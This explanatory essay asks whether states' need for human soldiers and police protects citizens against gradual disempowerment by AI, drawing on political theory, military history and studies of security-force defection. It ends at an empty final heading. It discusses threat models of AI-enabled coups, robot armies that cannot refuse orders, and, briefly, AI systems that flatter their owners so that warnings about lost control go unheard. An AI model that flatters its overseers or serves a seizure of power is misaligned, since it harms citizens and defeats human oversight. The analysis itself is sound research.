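# Do states' need for human soldiers and police block gradual disempowerment?

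## What is the objection, and which part of the argument does it dispute?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), contrasting it with the more familiar scenario in which an AI system suddenly seizes control.

One common objection is that states ultimately rule by force and need people to apply it, namely soldiers, police officers and intelligence staff (together called the security forces). If a government cannot do without these people, the citizens they grew up among keep some leverage, meaning the power to win concessions from a state by withholding something it needs. Citizens would keep this leverage even if machines did all other work and the state no longer depended on their taxes. The main reply is that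 machines can do the work of soldiers and police too.

### Why states serve their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for the degree to which any system, whether a government or a computer program, satisfies what people want. They think modern states are fairly well aligned, partly because of voting and partly because states depend on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. They suspect that this dependence matters more than elections do, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a state without it. They cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. Autocrats feel the pressure less, but even a totalitarian state has to find human agents for its security apparatus. Rentier states, by contrast, live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depend little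 on taxing their citizens.

They discuss the security forces in a few short paragraphs. A government cannot antagonise its own forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because the forces could then overthrow it or let somebody else do so. The forces can also refuse particular orders, either as whole organisations or one person at a time. Defection means refusal by members of the security forces, whether they stand aside, desert or change sides. The population can also revolt as a last resort, and even the possibility of unrest makes governments more responsive.

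Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken people's ability to resist the state. Autonomous military units could replace people who might refuse orders, surveillance could reach much further, and a sufficiently advanced state might predict and shut down unrest before it put pressure on anyone. They word these claims cautiously but support them thinly, which leaves this part of their argument vulnerable to the objection. They rely on two earlier works, one on digital repression and one on malicious uses of AI, and don't estimate how many human soldiers a state would still need or when that number would fall far enough to matter.

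They explain better why a government would want to automate. Besides military competition and lower costs, they list control, because an AI system that its owners really do control builds no power base of its own and does not challenge authority out of personal conviction. So a ruler has a reason to replace soldiers and police because of the same discretion that gives citizens leverage.

### The objection in four premises

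Spelled out, the objection runs like this:

1. A government's rule rests, in the last resort, on force.
2. Applying force takes many people.
3. Those people share the interests of ordinary citizens, or citizens can win them over.
4. Premises 2 and 3 will remain true however good AI becomes.

If all four hold, citizens keep leverage over the state even when it has no use for their work or their taxes.

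Kulveit and colleagues accept the first two premises and most of the third, but deny the fourth. They already agree that every dictator so far has needed guards, so a critic must show that future dictators will need them too.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, even by the account in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper notes that a rentier state can use its money to keep the loyalty of important groups, including the military. If oil money can buy soldiers' loyalty, so can the profits of an automated economy. The state's need for soldiers would then give leverage to the soldiers and perhaps to nobody else. It therefore remains in dispute whether machines can take over the work of soldiers and police, and how much the need for people to do that work ever restrained states.

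The first three premises are centuries old. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily, since "Force is always on the side of the governed". He concluded that government rests on opinion. People obey because they think the government useful, or because they believe in its right to rule and in the property rights it upholds. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks (slave soldiers) or his praetorian guard "like men, by their opinion". He could not rule by fear alone, because one man's own strength can overpower only a few people.

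Automation undermines that last step. An army of obedient machines would extend one man's strength as far as the machines could travel, and they would have no opinions for him to win over. Even without machines, Hume's example is less reassuring than it first appears, because the ruler has to persuade only his guards and can rule his subjects by force.

The French judge and writer Étienne de La Boétie had gone further two centuries earlier in *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. He observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and must borrow from his subjects all the others he uses to spy on them and beat them. His remedy was for subjects to stop lending them: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed." This is the most hopeful version of the objection. But La Boétie later explained why subjects keep serving. He thought a chain of people who profit from the tyrant's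 rule protects him, rather than guards and weapons. More Roman emperors, he wrote, were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. Five or six intimates share the plunder, six hundred people profit under them, six thousand hold posts under the six hundred, and in the end millions have some stake in the arrangement. This account gives reason to doubt premise 3.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on an internet forum, presents a modern version of the argument, according to which weapons have become so expensive that only a system its inhabitants widely believe in can afford enough of them to compete with other great powers. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that this will last. Mass-produced smart weapons may let a state be militarily strong without being popular, and robot soldiers may carry out orders that human soldiers would balk at.

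### Being needed

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Even the North Korean government, he said, has to feed its farmers and soldiers. Duvenaud cared much less about who or what governs. He would not find a machine government very frightening if humans were still indispensable in some important roles, but he would be frightened of a human dictator who did not need citizens. 80,000 Hours published the interview in January 2026.

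Taken at face value, this concedes a good deal to the objection. Soldiering is an important role, and if it had to stay human, Duvenaud would have much less to fear. But while a state's need for its people limits how badly it treats them, that limit can still allow very bad treatment. North Korea feeds its soldiers and is still highly repressive. Duvenaud also said that even the worst governments have killed only a small fraction of their people, and named Cambodia as the likely worst case, but by the usual estimates the Khmer Rouge killed around a fifth of the population or more.

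Human soldiers also make coups difficult. Duvenaud pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that if somebody goes on the radio today and claims to be the new president, people can call soldiers they know and ask what is going on. The plotter has to persuade many commanders and troops, any of whom may refuse, whereas a few people with administrator access to a robot army would not have to persuade anyone. Duvenaud therefore thought the most likely course was a gradual loss of human influence until much of the military is automated, followed by a faster seizure of power. That seizure could be an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to do what would otherwise need many cooperating people.

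In support, Duvenaud also cited the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account that Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s because musket armies had become more competitive, and that elites who disliked the change had to go along with it. Duvenaud suggested that if military competition could force rulers to invest in their people, it could also force them to invest less.

### Do a few people lose power, or does everyone?

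The objection might block the conclusion that most citizens lose power to a small number of people, or the conclusion that all humans lose power, including presidents and chief executives. These conclusions call for different arguments.

Protecting ordinary citizens takes all four premises, with a great deal resting on the third, since a well-paid army can keep a small elite in office for a long time. Showing that humanity as a whole keeps some power takes less. As long as a state cannot apply force without people, those people can refuse, and that is human influence of a sort even if they care nothing for their fellow citizens. (They do have to be capable of using it. Soldiers who never question an order restrain nobody.)

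If machines replace human soldiers, it follows fairly easily that ordinary citizens lose power, but not that everyone does. Tom Davidson (2025) raised this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that Davidson labelled very rough. Davidson agreed that states lose their incentive to look after citizens whose labour is worthless, but could not see how the people leading those states would lose power too unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they failed to pursue what their owners wanted. Davidson argued that the few dozen people who run the dominant countries and the leading AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and are few enough to strike a bargain, so those with formal power over the state would keep it. Davidson guessed that a world in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI was about ten times less likely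 than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

In a comment beneath Davidson's notes, Kulveit asked why formal power should continue to bring real power. British officials still collect revenue in the King's name, as they did in the thirteenth century, but the King now has very little say in how much they collect or how it is spent. Kulveit thought that the person nominally in charge of a large institution is often closer to its servant. Humans could similarly keep only formal power over government AI. If the AI serves the US government in general, humans will end up approving its decisions as a formality. If it instead serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expected both the American state and American citizens to fight that.

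The example of the King is a problem for Kulveit. Another commenter on the same post objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers with those precedents in mind. On that reading, royal power became a formality because other people could raise forces against it, which is premise 1 again. Kulveit's remark about dictatorship also depends on that premise. Citizens and officials can fight a would-be dictator only if they have the means, and *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that they will have less and less. The two positions are compatible if the fight comes early, while courts still work and soldiers can still choose a side.

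Davidson also asked why officeholders would not see the danger and change the AI's goals. The best answer comes from Davidson's original notes, which suggest that companies and states might prefer AI that flatters them, so nobody in charge would hear the warning. Davidson found this answer more convincing than expected but still did not consider the risk large. Ordinary citizens losing power seems the more likely outcome, and the one the objection most needs to work against.

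### Would people let it happen?

The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He thinks gradual scenarios include feedback that makes each danger worse but leave out feedback that would check it, so society slides towards catastrophe while its members look on. In his reading, Kulveit and his co-authors barely consider open conflict and assume that AI-equipped security forces will hold off a revolution. He expects organised resistance before or during the spread of AI, and cites the Luddites, who broke machines in England in 1811–1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's displaced workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

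The criticism of the text is fair, because *Gradual Disempowerment* asserts its claim about holding off revolution more than it argues for it. But the precedents show only that people revolt. Jedlička grants that their direct effects were often short-lived, and the soldiers who helped put down the Luddites were human. He also imagines opposition from "AI-loyalists", workers and firms that depend on the AI industry for their livelihoods and would defend it. This is La Boétie's chain of profit applied to AI. His point is strongest on timing, because the restraints that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes apply if a revolt breaks out while the police are still human, but may not apply afterwards.

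Kulveit and colleagues do explain why people may fail to act in time. Pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Voters might use the state to protect their economic position, for example, but companies that gain from replacing workers will spend their growing wealth on influencing both the state and public opinion. Some remedies make matters worse. If the government taxes AI profits and uses the money to support everyone, it gains economic leverage over its citizens just as they lose theirs over it. A country that holds back on its own may fall behind those that do not. There may also be little to revolt against for a long time, since the early stages could bring economic growth, less crime and better public services.

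How much that would comfort people is uncertain. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud expected rather a lot of conflict, because people without jobs, dependent on state payments, would have the time and motive to become full-time activists, and governments, unable to tolerate the disruption, would crack down. He thought coordination among leaders might still prevent the worst. Otherwise, someone has to carry out the crackdown, and as long as that job falls to human police officers, they can refuse.

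## Did the need for soldiers win ordinary people political power?

The historical case for the objection is that rulers who needed large armies had to grant rights to get them. Charles Tilly described this bargain in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). When a rival raises a larger army, a ruler has to match it or risk conquest. That takes recruits, and money to arm and feed them, which must come from subjects who can hide from recruiters, desert, dodge taxes or rebel. Overpowering them all is slow and expensive, so the ruler bargains, and over time the subjects gain courts, assemblies that vote on taxes, and eventually pensions and elections.

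Tilly did not expect this outcome everywhere. In Russia, where there was little trade to tax, the tsars dealt with landlords, who delivered their peasants as recruits. Many states that became independent after 1945 got weapons and money from abroad, so they built strong armies without much bargaining with citizens.

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed the military participation ratio, the share of a population that serves in its armed forces. He expected a higher ratio to narrow the gap between the top and bottom of society. In *Forged Through Fire* (2017), the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth added that wars had to require money as well as men. They argued that democracies that gave everyone the vote and still protected property emerged in a "Goldilocks zone", where monarchies had already built a working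 administration and wars were terrible but survivable with full mobilisation.

### Why give votes when money would do?

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) uses a mathematical model to explain why an elite that needs soldiers might give up power instead of simply paying them more. In the model, a rich minority governs a poorer majority who do all the fighting. Each soldier would rather not fight hard, the state can only partly observe who does, and the country loses if too few do. The elite can offer nothing, promise to redistribute income, or promise the vote.

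Suppose a member of the elite earns A a year and the average income is Y. A democracy would tax everyone at rate t and share out the proceeds equally, while a defeat would cost everyone a fraction L of their income for ever. Under democracy the rich person ends up with (1 − t)A + tY, and after a defeat with (1 − L)A. Conceding democracy is better than losing when

L × A > t × (A − Y).

If A is 100, Y is 40 and t is 50 per cent, democracy costs the rich person 30 a year, so conceding it is worthwhile only if defeat would cost more than that.

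The elite must also have a reason to keep its promise in peacetime. If it breaks its word, it faces no consequences until the next war, when the soldiers won't exert themselves. Just after a war, when another is likely, fear of this can be enough to make the elite grant the vote. A promise of money has to hold through long periods of peace as well, when the elite is most tempted to stop paying. So a weak foreign threat brings no concessions, and a very severe one brings redistribution without the vote, because the elite can never safely break its word. The vote is most likely under a moderate threat, provided that fighting is hard enough on the soldiers.

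In the model, the elite cannot terrorise soldiers into fighting, and it can never take democracy back once it has conceded it. Both simplifications matter a great deal here.

Mass war may have sped up democratization in some countries, but others became democratic without it. The dates of reform in Britain and Germany give the theory some support. In 1910 only 18 per cent of Britain's population and 22 per cent of Germany's could vote. Britain's 1918 reform raised its electorate from 8 million to 21 million, and Germany became a democracy in 1919. But Ticchi and Vindigni's list of countries that adopted universal suffrage around the First World War also includes Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, which were all neutral. They also accept that Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without a major war, and cite fear of revolution and quarrels within the elite as causes.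 India adopted universal suffrage after independence and has never had conscription.

### The century of the mass army

Ferejohn, in NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy* (2017), links early concessions to gunpowder. Medieval cavalry needed few peasants, so aristocrats kept power, but infantry with guns needed many. The timing fits this account poorly, as a commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* pointed out, because longbows, pikes and guns had clearly overtaken mounted knights by about 1500 without democracy following.

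*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) offers a good explanation for the delay. It compiles army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and analyses 443 country-years of war. On average, these powers had 1.8 per cent of their population under arms in the seventeenth century, 1.6 in the eighteenth, 1.7 in the nineteenth and 3.4 in the twentieth. Guns did not raise this share much because armies still had to be fed. Before railways, soldiers relied on food from the surrounding land or from wagons, which could not have fed an army of millions.

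Onorato and colleagues then compared each country with itself before and after three dates. They found no significant change after 1789, although historians often credit the French Revolution with inventing the nation in arms. After 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways, wartime armies were about 2 million men larger on average and included an extra 2.1 percentage points of the population. After 1970, roughly when modern cruise missiles arrived, that share fell by 2.0 points, nearly reversing the increase.

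The evidence on railways is stronger than the evidence on missiles. Countries with more track mobilised more people, even after controlling for population, income, literacy and democracy. The evidence on missiles is weaker because great powers fought few wars after 1970, and countries that acquired missiles may have shrunk their armies for other reasons. Still, if the broad picture is right, great powers needed mass armies for only about a century, and that need was fading long before AI became a concern.

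War's effect on democracy seems to have changed as well. In *War and Democratic Backsliding*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2026) studied all conflicts since 1948 and found that the outbreak of fighting causes a large and lasting decline in democracy, through censorship, purges of judges and suspended constitutions. The decline appears in civil wars but not in wars between states, so it does not directly contradict the older bargain, but it shows that governments can use a war to take rights away.

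### Taxing the rich

Taxes offer a more precise test than the vote, because researchers can measure them year by year. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) recorded the top rate of income tax in twenty countries from 1800 to 2013. Using data at five-year intervals, they found that mobilising for mass war raised the top rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, while giving all men the vote had no such effect. They found the same pattern for inheritance taxes in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*.

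Scheve and Stasavage explain this more by fairness than by the leverage soldiers had from any threat to stop fighting. The state had conscripted labour but not capital, and the owners of capital profited from wartime demand, so taxing them seemed fair compensation. In Canada, the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax in July, while labour groups and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth".

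Elections appear to have mattered too. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's calculations, mass mobilisation raised the top tax rate by about 24 percentage points where elections were competitive and about 1 point where they were not. In another, the increases were about 16 and 11 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the larger gap is real, conscripts gained most where they already had some political power.

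Governments also had war debts to pay, and comparisons between countries cannot easily separate the effects of debt from those of fairness. In *The Costs of War*, Tchaouchev (2025) therefore compared places within one country, which shared the same national debt. Tchaouchev matched the home addresses of 839,626 British war dead to the 509 constituencies of England and Wales. For each extra percentage point of local conscripts killed, left-wing parties gained 0.47 percentage points of the vote between 1918 and 1935. Across 424 parliamentary votes on taxation, members from harder-hit places were more likely to support progressive taxes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives. Tchaouchev does not rule out that debt also mattered. Other researchers found that German areas with more war dead gave more support to the extreme right, so bereavement did not push voters left everywhere.

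The rich could also resist. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to eighteen countries and found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where they lacked the economic resources to prevent it. On this evidence, military service gave people a strong claim, but they still needed votes and weak opponents to have it met.

### Conscripts without power

Prussia is the classic hard case for the idea that the need for soldiers won ordinary people political power. After Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806, its government abolished serfdom, and a law of 1814 required men to serve five years in the standing army and fourteen in the militia. Germany later introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance from 1884 and pensions in 1889. German men could vote for a national parliament from 1871, but the more powerful upper house was controlled by Prussia, whose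 own voting system favoured the rich. The Kaiser promised equal suffrage in 1917, but democracy came only after defeat in the First World War, amid a serious threat of revolution.

Ticchi and Vindigni think Prussia fits their model, because it had no natural borders and faced an exceptional threat, so its rulers could credibly promise money and keep their power. It does fit, but they infer the size of the threat from geography and don't measure it separately. After 1871, France had an equally dangerous neighbour, yet it was a republic in which men could vote.

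Russian conscripts gained less. After Russia lost the Crimean War, the tsar announced the end of serfdom in 1861, and Onorato and colleagues date universal conscription to 1874, but Russia remained an autocracy. The Soviet Union mobilised more than 30 million people in the Second World War, and Stalin's dictatorship survived. North Korea has roughly 1.2 million people under arms out of some 26 million, between 4 and 5 per cent. That is a higher military participation ratio in peacetime than the twentieth-century great powers averaged at war. North Koreans nevertheless have little political power, so a high ratio is not enough by itself.

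In all these cases, refusing to serve was more dangerous than serving. A state can watch its units, punish deserters and hold families responsible. Ticchi and Vindigni's model leaves out this kind of terror, which is not new. Onorato and colleagues note that armies before mass conscription recruited desperate men for very low pay and controlled them with extremely severe punishments. Duvenaud's weaker claim, that life can only get so bad when a state needs you, fits the evidence better. Prussian peasants did gain land and pensions, but a ruler can look after useful people without giving them any political say.

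### Which fighters gain rights?

Another commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* thought the usual account was backwards, and that rights come when the best troops belong to a trained class large enough to need a vote and wealthy and educated enough to organise. The commenter's example was the hoplites of Athens, heavy infantry who bought their own armour. Easily replaced peasants, in this view, don't win liberty by serving. A reply added that Athens also depended on triremes, fast warships whose skilled rowers mostly came from the middle and lower classes.

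The rowers brought no expensive equipment, which is a problem for part of this view, though their skill may still have mattered. But the conscripts of 1914–18 were mostly neither wealthy nor highly trained, and many of them gained the vote. Britain mobilised 6.2 million men in that war, about 13 per cent of its population, and France and Germany mobilised around 20 per cent of theirs. A government that has already called up so many men cannot easily find replacements, even for simple jobs. Both theories may therefore come down to how hard fighters are to replace. When Athens ran short of rowers in 406 BC, for example, it used slaves and gave them their freedom.

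If so, some leverage would remain with smaller and more skilled armed forces, but fewer people would hold it. Medieval knights were hard to replace, and they used their position to win privileges for themselves.

### Do rights outlast the need for soldiers?

A democracy does not need a mass army to survive. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both stayed democratic. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has been a democracy for most of the time since. This weakens the objection, because it suggests that something other than military service has sustained citizens' power. It is also mildly reassuring about automation, since rights can evidently last for decades after the need that helped win them has gone. But these governments still needed workers, taxpayers and human police, and nobody has yet seen a democracy that needs none of them.

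The vote can also be taken away, although Ticchi and Vindigni's model treats it as permanent. Republicans who supported the Fifteenth Amendment, which barred states from denying the vote because of race, argued that black men had earned it by fighting in the American Civil War. General William Sherman said that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot." Southern states then denied most black citizens the vote for generations. In 1944, during another war that needed black soldiers, the Supreme Court struck down whites-only primary elections, and a *New York Times* commentator attributed the decision to the common sacrifices of wartime.

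High taxes on the rich did not last either. Scheve and Stasavage show in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich* that top rates fell in the later twentieth century even as average government revenue rose from 20 to 43 per cent of national income. They don't expect high rates to return, because precision weapons and drones have made mass armies unnecessary and so removed the strongest argument for compensation.

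### Oil states and hired soldiers

Rentier states come closest to a direct test of the objection, because they can do without their citizens' taxes but still need human soldiers and police. If needing soldiers and police were enough to protect people, citizens of rentier states should have about as much power as citizens of other states.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He found tentative support for three explanations: oil governments reduce discontent with low taxes and generous spending, they can afford larger security forces, and oil wealth does not move people into the kinds of jobs and education that encourage them to demand a say in government.

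Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil, and many were autocracies before drilling began, so they followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century. They found that growing reliance on resources did not make countries more authoritarian, and in some analyses it was associated with more democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to obstruct democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took control of the revenue from foreign companies, and that this effect appears in Haber and Menaldo's own data once the analysis allows for the change.

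Haber and Menaldo's result is some of the best evidence for the objection. If a state can stop depending on taxes without its citizens losing power, perhaps its need for soldiers, or something else, is protecting them. If Ross is right, the need for soldiers does not make up for the state no longer needing its citizens' taxes. Ross's later argument seems stronger, since it explains why the long series and the recent one give different results. But the dispute is about averages, and neither side measured soldiers' leverage directly.

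Bahrain shows how a ruler can need soldiers without depending on citizens. A Sunni royal family governs a country with a Shia majority. It has largely kept Shia citizens out of the army and police, instead recruiting Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen and giving some of them citizenship. When mass protests broke out in 2011, Saudi and Emirati forces also came to the government's aid. The objection's premise 3, that those who apply force share ordinary citizens' interests or can be won over by them, is weakest in a state like this.

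States have long hired foreign soldiers. Foreigners made up about half of the Dutch army during its long war with Spain, according to a historian whom Onorato and colleagues cite, and more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years War. Hiring them allowed small countries with enough money to fight much larger ones. A great power would struggle to hire millions of foreigners, but it would not have to if it needed only a small force to control its own population. Foreign recruits can use their leverage to get better pay for themselves.

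### Forecasts from this history

In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that democracy will probably recede over the coming centuries. States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Garfinkel drew on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think industrialisation made elites less afraid of how people would vote and more afraid of what they might do if denied the vote. Automation could reverse both changes. Elites would have less to fear from people without the vote, because strikes and resistance to conscription would lose their force and machines might suppress protests. Voters living on state payments would also have more reason to demand redistribution. Garfinkel estimated a chance of about four in five that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially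 smaller share of people will live in democracies.

That number is hard to defend. Garfinkel acknowledged that theories of democratisation are difficult to confirm, and a reader objected that nobody had counted how often two-century trends reverse. The reader suggested staying closer to even odds until someone has counted.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, a paper for a conference on safe and ethical AI, reviewed the literature on why democracies arose and survived, and asked which of those causes AI would weaken. Von Knebel expects governments to depend less on civilian armies even if drones do not replace all soldiers soon, and then to have no reason to offer the vote in return for service. The paper treats military automation as a contributing cause, though, and considers the automation of ordinary work and rising inequality more dangerous. For the link between service and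 suffrage it relies heavily on Ticchi and Vindigni and on Onorato and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence on that point.

Von Knebel also considers a future more like the Gulf monarchies, in which elites no longer need their citizens but provide basic services to keep them content. Such autocracies might be the most stable, because they would have popular support. The political scientist Erik Gartzke noted in *Democracy and Robots* (2018) that rulers who can repress people easily may still have to reward those who do knowledge work, because it is hard to extract by force. That protection would end once machines could do the knowledge work too.

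## When do soldiers and police refuse orders, and how many must refuse?

A government that doesn't need a mass army still needs people to clear protesters from a square or break a strike, and those people can refuse. Refusals have sometimes helped bring governments down within days. In other cases, thousands of soldiers refused but the government survived because it found enough others who would shoot.

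### Defection and the success of protest campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to replace a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. The study counted a defection only where orders went unexecuted on a large scale, so a few deserters did not qualify.

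One study of 94 nonviolent campaigns reported that defection by security forces multiplied the odds of success by 46. If a campaign had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding while the security forces stayed loyal, defection would raise that chance to about 84 per cent. But defections occurred in only 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so almost half succeeded without them. In violent campaigns, defection had no statistically significant effect.

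It is also unclear whether defections cause campaigns to succeed or result from their success. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign once, at its peak, and acknowledge that this design cannot establish causality. Soldiers may defect because a campaign is already winning. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak 2020) cites earlier research suggesting that they often do, since few people want to fight for the losing side. If so, part of the apparent effect of defections comes from soldiers correctly judging that the ruler is likely to lose.

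Other researchers have criticised the comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, re-ran the main analyses from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, and found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was, on average, enough to overturn the result. Researchers easily miss such failures, because a peaceful protest that the police crush in a week attracts little attention. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that some results in the book were misreported in ways that favoured its argument. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026.

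These criticisms weaken the evidence for the effectiveness of nonviolence more than the evidence for the importance of defection. Security forces presumably obeyed in most of the failed campaigns missing from the data, so including those campaigns would probably strengthen the link between obedience and defeat.

Stephan and Chenoweth expected peaceful protest to win soldiers over, but found no significant effect on defection. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, think the evidence has been mixed because researchers grouped different kinds of disloyalty together. They found that members of the security forces were more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support during nonviolent campaigns, and more likely to desert or change sides during violent ones. This makes sense, because a policeman who turns up late or aims over protesters'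 heads takes a smaller risk than one who deserts.

Recent movements have done much worse than the historical average. According to the Nonviolent Action Lab, a research group at Harvard, governments have defeated about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010.

### Do conscripts refuse more often?

If soldiers refuse because the protesters are people like them, conscripts should refuse more often than professionals. Many protesters believe they do. In an online experiment during Algeria's mass protests of 2019, Cebul and Grewal (2022, *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*) reminded some Algerians that their army consisted largely of conscripts. Those people expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. They thought officers might want to defend the government but ordinary soldiers would resist. Comparing countries between 1945 and 2013,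 Cebul and Grewal also found that conscription roughly doubled the likelihood of a nonviolent campaign starting in a given year, and was associated with larger protests, more defections and more success.

Evidence on conscripts' behavior is less encouraging. *Divided loyalty* (Margulies and Johnson, 2025) used daily records of more than 36,000 protest events in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015. It found no evidence that conscription made soldiers less likely to use violence, and only weak evidence that having a larger share of the population in the military did. Governments with conscript armies were also more likely to send soldiers against protesters.

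Both results could be right. Cebul and Grewal mainly studied what protesters expect and when they mobilise, and on most days of protest, a refusal would not matter because the government is not close to falling. But Margulies and Johnson looked more directly at soldiers' behaviour, and their result counts against the objection's third premise, because coming from the same communities as protesters does not reliably stop soldiers from shooting at them.

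### What decided particular cases

In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government while several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen stood ready. Some militiamen had refused to turn out. More importantly, the government in Berlin gave no clear order, local party officials joined a public appeal for calm, and commanders held their men back. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had abandoned the East German government, and Dworschak, citing earlier work, treats this as a cause of large-scale defections that autumn.

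Four months earlier, the Chinese government had survived a refusal from higher up the chain of command. Major General Xu Qinxian declined to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing, and crowds blocked the first troops who tried to enter the city. The leadership removed Xu and assembled well over 100,000 troops from several regions. On the night of 3–4 June, the troops shot their way to Tiananmen Square. Xu's own army took part under other officers, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison.

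Egypt and Syria in 2011 show that the number of soldiers who refuse orders may explain little about whether a ruler falls. Few Egyptian soldiers deserted. After protesters overwhelmed the police, President Hosni Mubarak sent in the army, whose commanders announced that they would not use force against the people. Mubarak resigned eleven days later and the generals took over. In Syria, tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, most of them Sunni, but President Bashar al-Assad stayed in power for another thirteen years. Assad's family and many senior officers belonged to the Alawite minority and feared what would happen to them if the government fell, whereas Egypt's generals could expect to outlast their president. The Syrian government also gave the most sensitive work to units it trusted, including a division under Assad's brother, and later received help from Iran and Russia.

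Nepal in 2025 is harder to classify because the army clearly did not use all the force it had to save the government, but there is no public proof that it disobeyed an order to do so. On 8 September police fired on young people protesting against corruption and a ban on social media, and killed at least 19. The next day crowds burned the parliament building and the prime minister resigned. The army then hosted negotiations over a new government, as The Kathmandu Post described in *Inside the five days when Army headquarters became Nepal's political centre* (2026). An official committee could not establish who had fired the fatal shots and found no basis for charging senior security officials, the newspaper reported in *Panel finds no basis to prosecute security chiefs over September killings* (2026). Fear of prosecution gives soldiers and police little reason to refuse orders if nobody can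 establish who fired.

Iran is the clearest recent case of security forces obeying orders to use lethal force. Protests over the economy began in late December 2025. From 8 January the government cut telecommunications and sharply increased its use of lethal force, including machine guns mounted on vehicles, according to a UN expert's report covered by The Jerusalem Post. A UN mission later concluded that security forces had killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces" (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). The dead included at least 221 children. Some individuals may have refused without it being recorded during the blackout, but enough obeyed to carry out the killings in every province.

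### How rulers secure obedience

Assad relied on officers from a favoured group, and Bahrain recruited foreigners. China's leaders brought in units from outside Beijing, whose soldiers had fewer ties to the city's people. Iran keeps the Revolutionary Guards and their volunteer militia, the Basij, separate from the regular army.

Many rulers divide their forces so that one can stop another from staging a coup. But in *Military Defection*, Dahl (2016) found that defection during uprisings was more likely where rulers had used a broad set of precautions against coups. Such rulers often promote officers for their family or ethnic ties, discourage units from training together and move commanders around. These practices leave the army resentful and less capable, and its soldiers quicker to conclude that the government will lose.

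Dividing the forces by task seems to prevent defection better. Dworschak found less defection where separate forces had their own training and equipment for different jobs, such as fighting foreign armies and controlling unrest. Tunisia's interior ministry had a large force for controlling unrest, and the government called in the army only when that force could not cope. The army resented having to help put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984, but there are no accounts of it disobeying then. In 2011, under a different president, it stood aside.

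Pay is the simplest way to keep soldiers loyal. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models a rich elite that uses an army to prevent democracy. The elite can pay soldiers so far above the going rate that they have too much to lose by turning on it, pay them less and risk a coup, or give up repression and allow democracy. Paying for repression makes most sense for the elite when repression is likely to work and when inequality is high, since a democracy would redistribute more in an unequal society.

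### Why refusal spreads

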